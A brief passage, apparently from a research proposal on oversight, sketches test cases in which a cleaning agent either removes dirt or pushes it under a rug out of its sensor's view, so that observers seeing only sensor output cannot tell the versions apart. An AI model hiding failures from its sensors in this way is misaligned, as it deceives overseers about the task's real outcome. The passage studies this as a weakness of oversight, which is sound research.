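A final set of cases should put the fault in the sensor. In one version, "vacuum" would pick up the dirt, and in another it would push the dirt under the edge of a rug, where the sensor could not detect it. The program would be identical in both, so people could not tell the versions apart by reading it. Viewers might notice the difference if the recordings showed the actual room, but not if they showed only the sensor's output.
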